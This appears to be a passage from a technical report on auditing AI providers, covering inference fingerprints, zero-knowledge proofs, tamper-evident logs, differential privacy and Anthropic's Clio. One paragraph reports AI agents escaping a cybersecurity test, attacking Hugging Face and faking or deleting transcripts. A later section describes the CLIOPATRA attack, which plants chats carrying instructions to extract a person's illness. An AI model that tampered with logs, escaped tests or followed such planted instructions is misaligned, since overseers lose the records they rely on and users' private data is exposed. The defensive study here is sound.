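| Activation-DiFR | 0.375 | 30 |
| TOPLOC | 0.75 | 54 |

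These activation fingerprints are better at catching a provider that saves money by not running the correct model than one that lies about a conversation. They show that the text and the activations are consistent, but not that the model chose the words. A provider could write any answer it liked, feed it through the correct model, and record a valid fingerprint. The seed is therefore much better evidence for a complaint about what a model said. Activation fingerprints are also closely related to embeddings, so a provider that promises to keep no content should be cautious about storing them.

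Only someone with the model's weights, the billions of numbers that define it, can run any of these checks. For a closed model, that is usually the provider, which may be a party to the dispute. The provider would also have to keep every old version of the model and the software that ran it.

*IMMACULATE* (2026) describes a way to audit a provider without accessing any user's conversation. The provider publishes a hash of its model and, as the model answers, records some of its scores, about 1 kilobyte per token. An auditor sends ordinary-looking requests, then reveals who it is and demands proof that the correct model answered. Because the provider can't distinguish the auditor from anyone else beforehand, it has good reason to treat everyone honestly. This gives some confidence in the service as a whole but doesn't settle a dispute over one answer.

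### Zero-knowledge proofs

A cryptographic proof of inference lets someone check that a particular model produced an answer without running the model or having its weights. A proof is "zero-knowledge" if it reveals nothing except that the statement being proved is true. Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) proposes such proofs for users who want to check that a routing service hasn't substituted another model or that an attacker hasn't altered the reply.

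To make the proof, the provider writes the model's whole computation as polynomial equations and commits to every number in them. It must then show that the equations hold at points it couldn't predict when it made the commitment. This works because two different polynomials of degree *d* can agree at no more than *d* points. If the points come from a large enough set, a provider that changed even one number would almost certainly fail. *Sable* (Solberg, 2026) puts the chance that a false proof passes at about one in 2^103.

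Producing these proofs now takes far fewer resources, as the table shows, although the systems ran on different hardware and did not all prove the same thing.

| System | Model size | Time to make the proof | Size of the proof | Zero-knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| zkLLM | 7 billion parameters | 388 seconds | 0.18 MB | yes |
| Sable | 32 billion | 92.5 seconds for 4,096 tokens | 141 MB | no |
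| FlashProve | 400 billion, of which each token uses 16 billion | about 9 seconds per 1,024 tokens, in batches | 18.8 MB | yes |

*Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) gives the figures for zkLLM, and Solberg gives those for the other two. FlashProve, which Anthropic released in November 2026, has an overhead of 70 to 95 times, according to Pogorelec (2026) in *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models*.

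Proving everything would still be very expensive. If each of the invented service's requests had 1,024 tokens, FlashProve would need more than 1,000 high-end graphics processors running day and night. With Sable, a proof for 4,096 tokens costs 6.4 cents, so proving 10,000,000 requests of that length a day would cost $640,000. Proving only disputed answers is affordable, since proofs for five flagged requests from each of about 100 accounts would cost around $32. But the provider can't make a proof without the text, so under ZDR the user would have to send it back.

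Neither system proves exactly what a complainant would want. By default, FlashProve proves only a single token, the one the model rated most likely. It can check every token of a reply, but only by a looser standard, and it doesn't check the random sampling that models normally use. A reply that someone has cut short also passes, which would matter if the missing part were "but go to hospital if the pain gets worse".

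Sable covers the whole reply, including the random choices and the point at which the model stopped. However, its proofs apply only to a version of the model that computes with whole numbers, and the provider would have to serve that version to everyone. In one test, the whole-number version and the ordinary model had the same most likely next token at 86.3% of positions. Each proof also leaks a little information about the weights, and about 19,000 proofs would reveal them completely. Solberg therefore intends Sable for models whose weights are already public.

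Proving only part of the computation takes less computation than proving all of it, but gives much weaker assurance. In *Seal, Then Sample*, Lim and Yong (2026) divided a 70-billion-parameter model's computation into 163 pieces. The provider commits to the values passed between the pieces before learning which pieces it must prove. In their test, it proved the first and last pieces and three random ones, which took 21 minutes. If exactly one of the other 161 pieces was false, the chance of catching it was 3 in 161, or 1.9%. An even chance of finding the same fault would require 37 independent audits. Sampling might deter a provider that cheats on every request, but it gives almost no assurance about the single answer in a complaint.

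Zero-knowledge proofs could be more useful for proving the result of the automated check than for proving how the answer was produced. While the text is still in memory, the provider could prove, for example, that version 7 of its checker gave the committed prompt a score of 0.31. An auditor could later verify the score without seeing the prompt, the answer or the checker's weights.

Proving the checker's work would take less computation than proving the main model's, because the checker is much smaller. If a separate text classifier used 1% of the main model's computation, proving its work at FlashProve's overhead would take roughly 70% to 95% as much computation as running the main model again. That is too much for every request, but the provider could limit the proofs to the 10,180 requests that the invented service flags each day. A probe would take far more computation to prove, because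 its input comes from the main model and the proof would have to cover much of that model's computation. In either case, the auditor would learn that the checker gave the score, but not whether the score was fair.

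## Making the log hard to alter

A commitment can settle a dispute only if the provider's log still contains the value originally stored. Once the prompts and answers are gone, the log entries are most of the remaining evidence, and several parties might want to change them. An intruder may want to remove the traces of a break-in, and an employee may want to hide a mistake. A provider that has wrongly suspended an account may want to change a risk score from 0.31 to 0.91 to make the suspension look justified.

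AI agents can also interfere with logs. In 2026, OpenAI's models got out of an internal cybersecurity test and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. As Brömme recounts, the research organisations METR and Redwood Research found that about 700 agents took part and that there were attempts to fake, edit or delete transcripts.

Cryptography can't stop someone who controls a machine from deleting the files on it, but it can make the changes detectable.

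### Chained hashes

In a hash chain, each entry's hash also covers the hash of the entry before it. For entry *e_i*, the program computes

*h_i* = H(*h_(i−1)*, *e_i*)

and stores the result with the entry. Suppose someone changes the score in the sample entry from 0.31 to 0.91. The entry no longer matches its hash. If they recompute that hash, the next entry no longer matches, and so on. A checker who recomputes the chain from the beginning will find the first break. In Kodathala's gateway, the checking program also reports whether the break is a missing sequence number or an altered entry.

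Nothing follows the last entry, so someone can remove it without breaking the chain. Someone who controls the whole log can also change any entry and recompute every hash after it, and the new chain would pass every check. At a million hashes a second, a laptop could redo a year of the invented service's log (3.65 billion entries) in about an hour.

### Keys that change over time

The cryptographers Mihir Bellare and Bennet Yee were the first to define a stronger goal, which is that someone who breaks in today should not be able to forge yesterday's entries undetected. Schneier and Kelsey, in *Cryptographic Support for Secure Logs on Untrusted Machines*, achieve this with a secret key that the logging machine shares with a trusted machine elsewhere. For each entry, the logging machine uses the current key *A_j* to compute a tag on the latest hash in the chain. Nobody can compute the tag without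 the key. The machine then hashes the key to get the next one,

*A_(j+1)* = H(*A_j*),

and erases the old one.

Suppose an intruder takes over the logging machine at 09:20, about six minutes after the sample entry. The service has logged another 41,000 requests by then, and the machine has replaced its key each time. The intruder finds only the current key and can't run the hash backwards to recover earlier ones, so they can't make a valid tag for an altered version of the sample entry. If they delete the latest entries, they can't continue the log from the earlier point, because the key for the next entry is no longer on the machine. The trusted machine still has the first key, so it can compute all the others and check every tag.

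The method can't protect entries written after a break-in, because the intruder then controls what the machine writes. Schneier and Kelsey add that the method is unnecessary if the logging machine has a fast and reliable connection to the trusted machine, since it can send each entry there immediately. A large provider could usually do that.

The main weakness for oversight is that the trusted machine can compute every key. If the provider runs both machines, it can rewrite its own log with valid tags. The changing keys still protect the provider against intruders, but users have no such protection against the provider.

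### Tree-shaped logs

To check a single entry in a hash chain, an outsider has to work through the entries after it, which is slow. Crosby and Wallach (2009), in *Efficient Data Structures for Tamper-Evident Logging*, proposed arranging the hashes in a tree instead. In a log of 80 million entries, proving that a randomly chosen entry was present took 3 kilobytes of data with their tree, while a chain might need 800 megabytes.

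Certificate Transparency uses essentially the same tree for its public logs of the certificates that identify websites to browsers. *RFC 9162*, the specification by Laurie, Messeri and Stradling, gives an example with seven entries, numbered 0 to 6. A program hashes each entry, then hashes the results in pairs, so the hashes of entries 2 and 3 are combined into one hash, h23. The program keeps combining hashes until only one is left, the root, which changes if any entry changes.

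To prove that entry 3 is in the log, the log's keeper gives the checker three hashes, h2, h01 and h456, which are called an inclusion proof. The checker hashes entry 3 and combines the result with h2 to get h23. Combining that with h01 gives h0123, and adding h456 gives the root. If this root matches the one the checker already has, entry 3 is in the log unchanged.

Doubling the log adds only one hash to the proof. A year of the invented service's entries fits in a tree with 32 levels, which can hold about 4.3 billion entries. One proof therefore needs about 32 hashes of 32 bytes each, or roughly a kilobyte. A practical proof may also include the entry itself and a signature, which is probably why Crosby and Wallach's proof was larger. With a chain, the proof for an average entry would need about 58 gigabytes of hashes.

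A consistency proof shows that a newer log contains an older one unchanged. Suppose a checker saved the root when the example log had three entries. The keeper now supplies h01, h2, h3 and h456. The checker combines h01 with h2 to get the old root, then uses all four to get the new one. Because h01 and h2 are part of both calculations, the first three entries must be the same. For a year of the invented service, a consistency proof contains at most 33 hashes. An auditor who checked the log every day would receive less than 400 kilobytes of proofs a year.

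These trees are also fast enough for the hypothetical service, which averages 116 requests a second. Crosby and Wallach's prototype logged 1,750 events a second on one processor core in 2009.

Website certificates are public, so anyone may read a Certificate Transparency log. An AI provider would have to keep its entries private, but it could publish the root, a 32-byte hash that reveals nothing useful about them. An inclusion proof reveals slightly more, because it contains the hash of the neighbouring entry, which usually concerns someone else. Each entry should therefore include something unguessable, such as a commitment, so that the person who receives the proof can't check guesses about the neighbouring entry against its hash.

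### Publishing the latest hash

A provider could still rebuild the entire tree, just as it could recompute a chain. It could also keep two versions, one for the court and another for its customers, each valid on its own. Laurie and colleagues acknowledge that a dishonest log operator could show different people different versions, so they treat each operator as a trusted third party.

To prevent this, the provider has to send the root to someone outside its control before any dispute arises. It could send the root to a regulator or to a timestamping service that signs and dates it, or put it in a public log or in storage that blocks changes for a fixed period. Schneier and Kelsey suggest that machines write each other's latest hashes into their own logs, so that anyone who rewrites one log must rewrite the others too. Two competing AI providers could do the same.

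Someone also has to check the roots. In Crosby and Wallach's design, anyone who submits an entry passes the new root to independent auditors. The auditors compare the roots they have received and demand consistency proofs. The design works only if at least one auditor is honest.

The more often the provider publishes, the fewer entries it can rewrite. If it publishes daily, it could change up to 10 million entries before committing to them. Publishing hourly reduces this to about 417,000, and publishing every minute to about 7,000.

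The table shows what a checker would see in each case, assuming that the provider publishes the number of entries along with each root and that the person who edits or deletes a single entry doesn't recompute the later hashes.

| What someone does | With a hash chain alone | With a tree and published roots |
|---|---|---|
| Edits an entry | a hash doesn't match | the entry doesn't lead to the published root |
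| Deletes an entry from the middle | a sequence number is missing and the next hash doesn't match | the log doesn't lead to the published root |
| Deletes the last entries | nothing | the log has fewer entries than the published number |
| Rewrites the whole log | nothing | the consistency proof from an earlier root fails |
| Shows two people different logs | nothing | at least one log doesn't match the published root |
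| Never records a request | nothing | nothing |
| Records a false score | nothing | nothing |

### Logging systems for AI agents

Several systems proposed in 2026 apply these methods to AI agents. *Right to History* (2026) uses the Certificate Transparency design to record what agents do on a computer. *Agent Flight Recorder* (Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner, 2026) describes a recorder that intercepts each tool call. It records what the model proposed, which rules the system checked, whether a person approved, what ran and what changed as a result. It also records the documents the agent had used, the software versions running and who had delegated the task, but not the model's reasoning.

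The recorder encrypts these details and stores them separately. The log contains their hash and a few facts such as the time and the tool's name. After a set number of events, 100 in most of the tests, the recorder builds a tree and combines its root with the value from the previous batch. It then publishes the result on a blockchain, a public record that many independent computers maintain.

On artificial workloads, recording an event took a median of 48 microseconds, compared with 20 for an ordinary text log. At the end of each batch, the recorder took about 30 milliseconds to build the tree and sign the result. Each event took up 512 bytes, compared with 272 in the text log. Recording 10 million events a day would take about an hour of processor time and 5 gigabytes of storage daily.

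The structured fields also made the log easier to search. When Bindschaedler and colleagues searched the text log for a particular rule check, they got 79 matches, only one of them correct. Searching by field returned only the correct one.

They then tampered with a log of 10,000 events at ten positions. The hash chain alone exposed nine of ten edits and nine of ten deletions, missing only those at the last entry. The tree also exposed the edit and deletion at the last entry, but they detected a second version of the log only by comparing it with the published roots. The simulated attacker evidently didn't recompute the later hashes, since the chain alone would otherwise have exposed nothing. The chain's results therefore apply to a careless attacker but not to one who controls the whole log.

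Software already in use offers much less. *Hearsay* (Dai, Yang and colleagues, 2026) examined 16 frameworks for running AI agents and found none that kept a record an outsider could check without trusting the software that wrote it. Three had a log designed so that entries could be added but not changed or removed, but the same software wrote that log.

### Blockchain or public log

Bindschaedler and colleagues argue that only a blockchain works when two organisations have not agreed in advance whose log or timestamps to trust. They base this on a comparison of what each option requires people to trust, and did not test the alternatives.

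The cost of publishing roots depends on how many are published, not on how many entries they cover, so a service can lower it by publishing less often. Publishing one root costs an estimated $6.89 on Ethereum, a widely used blockchain, or about a fifth of a cent on a cheaper network built on top of it. If the invented service published a root after every 100 entries, it would pay about $690,000 a day on Ethereum or $230 on the cheaper network. Publishing once an hour would cost $165 a day on Ethereum or about 6 cents on the cheaper network.

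With a blockchain, too, the parties have to know in advance which account belongs to the provider, and someone has to have kept the disputed entry and its proof. The cheaper networks often depend on a single operator to order transactions, so an outage there can delay publication. Brömme adds that the order of hashes on a blockchain can reflect fees and delays instead of the order of events.

A provider, its customers and its regulator can agree on a public log in a contract or a regulation. If several independent organisations also compared the log's roots, keeping two versions of the log would be nearly as hard as keeping two versions of a blockchain. In that case, a blockchain seems to add little. It is more useful when one company's agent gives work to another company's agent and the companies have no contract that specifies a log.

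### Deleting content without breaking the log

Kodathala's gateway keeps a log that reveals every deletion but still accommodates the right to erasure. Each entry's hash covers the gateway's decision and the hash of the message, but not the encrypted message stored beside them, so wiping that message leaves the chain intact. The gateway marks the entry as redacted and adds a new entry recording the deletion.

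Kodathala calls this crypto-erasure, a term that usually means destroying the key instead of the encrypted text. Destroying the key is especially useful when there are backups. A provider may have copies of an encrypted message on many disks, but none can be read once the provider erases the only copy of the 32-byte key.

Deleting a key erases data only if the system can't compute the key again. Flight Recorder computes each event's key from a key for the whole batch, which it computes from one master secret, so deleting a single event's key achieves nothing. Bindschaedler and colleagues note that the operator has to destroy or replace the batch's key material. A separate random key for each user would make it simpler to erase one person's data and would limit what a court could read. With Flight Recorder, an operator can give an auditor the keys to three events and no others, but a court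 that obtained the batch key could read all 100 events in the batch.

Even after the text is unreadable, someone could use its hash to check guesses at a predictable message, such as the clinic's page of instructions. The log should therefore contain a commitment instead of a plain hash, and the provider should destroy the commitment's random value along with the key.

This still leaves the metadata, such as the account and the time. To erase that too, the provider can delete everything in the entry except its hash. Other people's proofs will still work, because they need only that hash. But an outsider would then have trouble telling a lawful deletion from a cover-up. Crosby and Wallach propose attaching an attribute to each entry and including a summary of the attributes in the hashes above it. If the attribute were the date until which the provider must keep the entry, the provider could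 prove that it had not deleted any entry too early.

### What a sound log can leave out

None of these methods can show that the provider entered every event, or that an entry was true when the provider wrote it. *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (Zhao, 2026) proves the first point with an example. If an agent sends three emails and all three are logged, the log has the same entries, hashes, signatures and published roots as it would if the agent had also sent a fourth email that was never logged. A checker who sees only the log cannot tell these cases apart, and so can never properly conclude that the log is complete.

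Dai and colleagues showed that a hash chain doesn't detect records that were false when written. They added one to the records of Aider, a program that uses AI models to write code, and made Aider write false records. In 14 runs Aider left out the model's reply, and in another 14 it added a sentence the model had never produced. The chain passed the check in all 28 runs.

Omissions also happen by accident. SWE-agent, another widely used coding program, accepts only one tool call at a time. When a model sent several at once, the program rejected the reply and recorded neither the reply nor the rejection. This and a similar fault left gaps in the logs of 19 of 28 runs with one model.

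Sequence numbers help a little. If the provider numbers each request on arrival, deleting an entry later leaves a gap, but a request that was never numbered leaves none. Numbering each account's requests separately works better, because the user's software can count the requests it sends and detect a mismatch if, for example, it sent 200 and the log lists only 199.

Receipts give users some evidence of what the log should contain. When someone submits a certificate to a Certificate Transparency log, the log returns a signed timestamp. Anyone who has the timestamp can later demand an inclusion proof, which shows that the certificate is in the log, and failure to provide one is evidence of misconduct. An AI provider's signed receipts could work the same way. If users' software checked a random 1% of receipts, a provider that had left out 1,000 entries would have about a 0.004% chance of escaping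 notice, but a provider that had left out only one would have a 99% chance.

Receipts are also useful only if the person who has one wants the entry to be found. A wrongly accused user would complain about a missing entry, but someone misusing the service would have no reason to. An employee could therefore keep a friend's misuse out of the log with little risk that the friend would use a receipt to reveal it.

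A more reliable approach is to have someone else record the same events independently. In one of Zhao's examples, an agent's signed log lists three emails with attachments, but the company's mail server delivered four from the same account. The log passes every cryptographic check, and the extra email appears only in the server's records. The mismatch doesn't prove that the agent sent it, because a person may have used the account.

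Dai and colleagues tested this approach by recording the agent program's actions and its exchanges with the model outside the program, then comparing that recording with the program's own record. In runs with a model they had not used before, and with the rules fixed in advance, the comparison caught 64 of 66 altered records and wrongly flagged none of 84 unaltered ones. In a separate test, readers who had only the program's record did much worse. Anthropic's Sonnet 5 model caught 49% of altered records and wrongly suspected 5% of genuine ones, while majority votes among human readers caught 37% and wrongly suspected 10%.

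Standards for agent logs don't yet require a second record. Zhao cites a September 2026 draft internet standard that requires audit records to be tamper-evident, but its minimum fields don't include details such as an email's recipient. Zhao proposes that each organisation also name an independent recorder for every important type of action.

For a chat service, the customer is the natural second recorder. A bank's gateway could count its employees' requests and keep a keyed hash of each, using a key it shares with the provider. If the gateway counted 50,000 requests in a day and the provider's log listed 49,998, comparing the hashes would identify the missing two without either side storing any text. This wouldn't help if the bank and the provider both wanted to hide the same incident from a regulator, and people with individual accounts have no such gateway. Data can also leak from the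 second record, so Zhao recommends keeping only the necessary fields and limiting access and retention.

The bank's gateway could confirm that a request took place, but not that the provider's check scored it 0.31, because only the provider runs the check. To test the score, someone would still have to rerun the check on the user's copy of the text, preferably with an auditor watching.

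## Counting misuse across users under differential privacy

A regulator can learn how common misuse is without seeing anyone's prompts or name. The provider could publish a single number, such as how many accounts its checks flagged in the last 20 days. But an exact count can reveal who was flagged. Suppose a law firm with 12 accounts receives a monthly count of its own flagged accounts, and the count goes from 0 to 1 in the month a new associate joins. Everyone at the firm will probably guess that the new associate was flagged.

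Differential privacy (DP) limits how much a published result can depend on any one person's data. The publisher does this by adding random noise to the result before releasing it.

### What epsilon means

Liu, Cohen and colleagues (2025), in *URANIA*, give the standard definition. Take two datasets, *D* and *D′*, that are identical except that one contains an extra record. A program *M* is differentially private if, for every set *E* of possible results,

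Pr[*M*(*D*) ∈ *E*] ≤ e^ε × Pr[*M*(*D′*) ∈ *E*] + δ.

Under differential privacy, adding or removing one record can multiply the probability of any result by at most e^ε, apart from a tiny allowance δ (delta). At an epsilon of 0.1 the factor is about 1.1, so any result is nearly as likely with the record as without it. At 1 the factor is about 2.7, and at 10 it is about 22,000, which hardly limits the record's effect.

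Suppose the invented service's checks have correctly marked its 100 misusing accounts, and a program counts them. One account can change the count by at most 1. With epsilon set to 1, the program adds a random whole number to the count, and the probability of each number falls by a factor of e with each step away from zero. It adds 0 about 46% of the time, and a number from −3 to 3 about 97% of the time. If the published figure is 103, the noise was 3. If one misuser had not used the service, the true count would have been 99, and the same figure would have required noise of 4, which is less likely by exactly a factor of e. This program satisfies the definition with δ = 0.

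The strength of the privacy guarantee depends on what counts as a record. If the noise hides only one request, the guarantee is 200 times weaker for an account that sends 200 requests. The calculations below assume enough noise to hide a whole account.

### Where to add the noise

In central DP, one program does the counting and adds noise once. The published count of 100 then has a typical error (standard deviation) of about 1.4. The program sees the exact count and every account's mark, so people have to trust whoever runs it.

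They can avoid that by adding noise on each person's device before anything leaves it. Cheu, Lagzdin and colleagues (2025), in *Toward provably private analytics and insights into GenAI use*, note that this makes the results less useful. At the invented service, it makes them useless. At epsilon 1, each device has a 73% chance of reporting truthfully whether its account has misused the service, and otherwise reports the opposite. Anyone whose device reports misuse can therefore plausibly deny it. But about 269,000 of the million accounts would report misuse, nearly all of them falsely. The 100 real misusers would raise the expected number of reports by only 46, while chance alone would typically move it by 443. An estimate of the number of misusers would therefore typically be off by about 960. A misuser who controls the device could also make it always report no misuse.

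As a compromise, each customer could count misuse among its own accounts. With 1,000 customers of 1,000 accounts each, if every customer added the same kind of noise as in a central count, the total would have an error of about 43, so 100 misusers would be just about detectable. Cheu and colleagues describe a further improvement that uses cryptography to reveal only the sum of the counts. Each party can then add a small share of the noise, and the total is about as accurate as a central count. Google Research's *Private analytics via zero-trust aggregation* combines this sort of cryptography with protected hardware.

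Publishing more often also reduces accuracy, because the epsilons of separate releases add up. To publish every day for 20 days with a total epsilon of 1, the provider can use only 0.05 a day, which raises the central error to about 28. Readers could still see that there were roughly 100 misusers, but not that the number had risen to 120. The total also keeps growing for people who stay. Someone who uses the service all year, with one count published every 20 days at epsilon 1, reaches a total of about 18.

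The noise may be the smaller problem, though, because DP does not correct the checks' mistakes. About 181,100 accounts would get at least one flag in 20 days, nearly all of them innocent, and chance alone would move that figure by about 385 from one period to the next. Even a very accurate count of those accounts would be almost useless for measuring misuse. The true count of accounts with five or more flags is about 102, and keeping the error to 1.4 is useful there.

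### What a private count can't do

Suppose someone uses the published figure to test whether a particular account was among the misusers. Let *E* be all the results that make the test answer yes. The probability of *E* with the account in the data is the test's detection rate, and the probability without it is the false positive rate. The definition then becomes

detection rate ≤ e^ε × false positive rate + δ.

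At epsilon 1, a test with a 0.1% chance of wrongly identifying an innocent user as a misuser has at most a 0.27% chance of detecting a real one. This limit holds for any test, whatever else the tester knows. Applied to every account at the invented service, such a test would wrongly identify about 1,000 innocent people and detect, on average, fewer than one of the 100 misusers. Acting directly on accounts with five flags would catch essentially all 100 misusers, along with two innocent users.

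Differential privacy (DP) can be used to measure how common misuse is, but by design it can't be used to identify who is responsible. A provider that wants to warn or suspend anyone has to keep a separate record of each account's flags, which the DP guarantee doesn't cover. DP is useful for statistics that the provider shares externally, such as with a regulator, or shows to its own analysts who don't need to know users' identities.

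The table shows how the limit on detection and the two kinds of error change with epsilon at the invented service.

| Epsilon | Highest detection rate at 0.1% false positives | Error of the central count | Error of the on-device count |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.11% | 14 | 10,000 |
| 1 | 0.27% | 1.4 | 960 |
| 3 | 2% | 0.3 | 235 |
| 5 | 15% | 0.1 | 83 |
| 10 | no limit | 0.01 | 7 |

With noise on every device, 100 misusers become visible only at an epsilon so high that the guarantee to each person has mostly gone.

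The guarantee also weakens for groups. Removing one account can multiply the probability by up to e^ε, so removing *k* accounts can multiply it by up to e^(*k*ε). At epsilon 1 and 0.1% false positives, the highest detection rate is 2% for three accounts and 40% for six, and there is no limit for seven or more.

This mostly helps oversight. If someone spreads a campaign over 40 new accounts and the checks detect it on each one, the count rises by 40, far more than the noise could explain. The provider learns that something has started, but not which accounts are involved. However, innocent groups also lose protection. If ten lawyers at one firm all ask about the same case, a published count of such questions could reveal that the firm is working on it.

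### Clio

Someone has to think of a category of misuse before it can be counted. *Clio* (Tamkin, McCain et al., 2024) describes a system that Anthropic built to discover categories in real conversations. A small Claude model reads each conversation and answers a question about it, such as what task the user wants done. Another program turns the answers into embeddings and groups similar ones. A larger Claude model reads a sample of the answers in each group and writes a title and a short description. Claude then arranges the groups, often thousands of them, into a hierarchy that analysts can browse. A run on 100,000 conversations cost an estimated $48.81. At that rate, a day's requests at the invented service would cost about $4,900.

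Clio protects privacy in four ways, none of which is differential privacy. The model that summarizes conversations has instructions to leave out private details. Clio discards groups with too few accounts or conversations. The model that describes the groups also has instructions to leave out private details, and a final model removes any descriptions that contain them. In a test on 5,000 conversations, an automated reviewer found private information in about 10% of the conversations, 1.5% of the summaries and none of the final descriptions. Tamkin and colleagues explain that formal guarantees are difficult to apply to a system that writes free text.

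In September 2024, Clio found a network of automated accounts writing spam for search engines, according to Anthropic's *Clio* (2024). No single conversation broke the rules, but many accounts were making similar requests on the same topic. Clio also found accounts that used one elaborate prompt structure for sexual role-play, and others that resold access to Claude. Some of these prompts differed enough to get past a search for matching text.

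Grouping conversations also helps show where safety classifiers go wrong. Tamkin and colleagues had Claude rate how worrying each of 500,000 conversations was, then compared the average rating in each group with how often Anthropic's classifiers had flagged it. The two agreed fairly well, with a correlation of 0.71. Where they disagreed, the classifiers had often flagged job seekers' CVs, ordinary programming questions about security, and the combat statistics of Dungeons & Dragons characters. They had also missed sexual content when the user asked for it as a translation. A provider can find these errors without having people read all the conversations, although Claude still has to read them.

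But when Anthropic uses Clio to catch misusers, it switches off two privacy protections, the minimum group size and the final check. Anthropic's *How does Clio analyze usage patterns while protecting user data?* confirms that staff can link these results to individual accounts. Only a small number of authorised staff may see them, and at the time of the 2024 paper Anthropic didn't suspend anyone based on Clio's results alone. As with a private count, only output that doesn't identify anyone is safe to share.

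Both versions can miss rare misuse. A random sample of a million requests from the invented service would contain about 20 bad ones. With a minimum group size of 50, the research version would discard them even if they were all in one group. The safety version would keep them, but they would probably be scattered among much larger groups of similar, harmless requests. Tamkin and colleagues say that Clio isn't useful for finding a single case of extreme misuse.

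The sizes of Clio's groups also don't measure how common misuse is. In August 2026, Anthropic's *Enabling independent research on how people use Claude* (2026) announced that Clio, now called Anthropic Insights, had produced data for three outside research teams, each from about 250,000 conversations. The researchers received only descriptions and totals, and Anthropic passed the groups that described misuse to its own safety team. Anthropic's *Appendix to “Enabling independent research on how people use Claude”* (2026) warned the researchers not to treat the groups as measurements. When asked what went wrong in each conversation, Claude finds something wrong in all of them, and the instructions for writing descriptions slightly favour groups that are clearly harmful. Two runs on the same data also produce different groups. Anthropic recommends using a classifier with fixed categories to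 measure how common something is.

### An attack on Clio

In *CLIOPATRA*, Annamalai, De Cristofaro and Kairouz (2026) tested whether an attacker could get past all of Clio's layers at once. They built a local copy of Clio and filled it with 1,000 real conversations from a public dataset, plus artificial chats in which people described their symptoms and medical history. The attacker tried to learn one person's disease from the published descriptions.

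The attacker knows the victim's age, gender and one symptom, perhaps from a mutual friend. They submit chats similar enough to the victim's to end up in the same group, and include instructions for the models that process them. The minimum group size then helps the attacker. If the minimum is 50 and the attacker plants 49 chats, Clio will normally publish the group only if the victim's chat has joined it.

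When the copy ran on Qwen models, the attacker named a disease for 65% of the targeted chats and was almost always right. With Claude models, for which Anthropic wrote Clio's instructions, the attacker named a disease for 17% and was right every time. Larger datasets made the attack harder. Against Claude models, an attacker who knew five symptoms succeeded with 26% of chats when the dataset held 1,000 conversations and 2% when it held 100,000.

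Annamalai and colleagues separately ran Clio's final check on 163 descriptions that had given away a disease. It found none of them unacceptable and gave more than half the best possible privacy rating. It treated age, gender and a common illness as generic facts, which is true of each one separately, but together such details are enough to reveal the illness to someone who already knows most of the others.

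Annamalai and colleagues reported the attack to Anthropic before publishing. Anthropic acknowledged the general risk, questioned whether the attack was feasible in practice, and said it was exploring better filters and tighter access. It later commissioned an audit from a privacy laboratory at Imperial College London, whose researchers had two weeks to identify people from the data Anthropic was about to publish. They identified no one, but they linked one group to a popular open-source project.

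The audit doesn't show whether the attack would work, because the auditors studied finished descriptions and planted no chats. Anthropic argued separately that an attacker wouldn't know when a study was sampling conversations or what the study was about, and that planted chats would have to survive random sampling, the minimum group size, and both automated and human review. Annamalai and colleagues replied that outside researchers, and the people they talk to, may now know a study's design in advance. They argued that the remaining obstacle is inserting a great many conversations, possibly millions, and cited Anthropic's own reporting as evidence that malicious actors do this routinely.

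Sampling protects a particular person quite well, which counts in Anthropic's favour. If a study drew 250,000 conversations from the 200 million requests that the invented service handles in 20 days, it would take one in 800. An attacker would have to plant about 39,000 chats for 49 to be selected, which a determined person could do. But the victim's chat would have only a 1 in 800 chance of selection, which the attacker couldn't change. Sampling would protect much less well against an attacker who planted chats on many subjects and didn't mind whose secrets came out. Annamalai and colleagues leave that attack to future work.

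(Peter Kairouz of Google, one of the three researchers, also helped to design the three systems described next, all of which use DP. That doesn't make the attack any less real, but he isn't a neutral party in the choice between Clio and its rivals.)

### Urania

Liu and colleagues designed Urania to do roughly what Clio does, but with a privacy guarantee that doesn't depend on how well a model follows instructions. Urania adds noise when it computes the centre of each group of similar conversations and when it counts the group's members, and it skips groups whose noisy count is too small. A model then reads a sample of conversations from each remaining group and picks up to five keywords for each conversation from a fixed list of about 200. Urania adds noise to the keyword counts, and a final model writes the group's description from only the most frequent keywords. That model receives no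 conversations or summaries of them, so it can't repeat anything from them except words on the list.

Clio's code isn't public, so Liu and colleagues built a simplified version to compare with Urania. The table shows how many of that version's topics Urania also found. The total epsilon is the sum of the amounts used for grouping, keywords and group sizes, plus 1 for choosing the keyword list.

| Setting | Total epsilon | Share of topics also found |
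|---|---|---|
| No noise | unlimited | 0.907 |
| Very low privacy | 17 | 0.723 |
| Low privacy | 14 | 0.461 |
| Medium privacy | 8 | 0.271 |
| High privacy | 5 | 0.078 |

This is a poor tradeoff. Even the "high privacy" setting allows a detection rate of up to 15% at 0.1% false positives, and it loses more than nine topics in ten. Liu and colleagues couldn't tell which topics went missing first, but small ones seem most likely, and most misuse is a small topic. The fixed list also makes descriptions vague. When a user asked whether the assistant spoke Russian, the simplified Clio filed the conversation under Russian language support, and Urania under "AI-Powered Applications and Open Source Technology". An AI judge rated Urania's descriptions better in 62% to 70% of comparisons, but in a separate test it gave both systems less than 1.4 out of 5 on average.

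Urania held up better than Clio against the planted chats. Annamalai and colleagues attacked Urania at an epsilon of 25, where the formal guarantee means very little. The attacker's confident answers were right only 15% to 51% of the time, depending on the model, compared with 100% against Clio. Urania's noise had put unrelated diseases into the descriptions, so the attacker could not tell a real leak from a random word. At an epsilon of 50, the attacker was right 58% to 100% of the time.

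Urania protects single conversations, not people. Someone who discusses the same illness in ten conversations is in the position of a group of ten.

### Google's pipeline

Google gets much more accurate results by sorting records into categories and publishing only noisy totals, with no free text. *Toward provably private insights into AI use* (Lagzdin and Ramage, 2025) describes how this works in Recorder, an app that transcribes speech on Google's Pixel phones. If users have agreed to help improve the app, their phones encrypt and upload some transcripts. Inside protected hardware, which is meant to stop even Google from looking in, a small language model sorts each transcript into a category such as "reminder" or "business meeting". A program then counts the transcripts in each category and adds noise at an epsilon of 1, and only the noisy totals leave the hardware.

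An analyst can change the question without weakening the privacy guarantee, because the guarantee comes from the counting and not from the language model. Lagzdin and Ramage point out that even a question written to single out one user would reveal nothing about that user.

Google's system also enforces a limit on repeated queries, which DP needs because averaging 100 noisy counts of the same accounts would remove most of the noise. Each upload carries rules about which programs may process it, at what epsilon, and how many times. A key service inside the hardware tracks what the analysts have used and releases no more keys once they reach the limit. Restarting the service to wipe its records would also destroy the keys. A provider that reported misuse figures to a regulator could use the same design to show that it had kept to its privacy budget.

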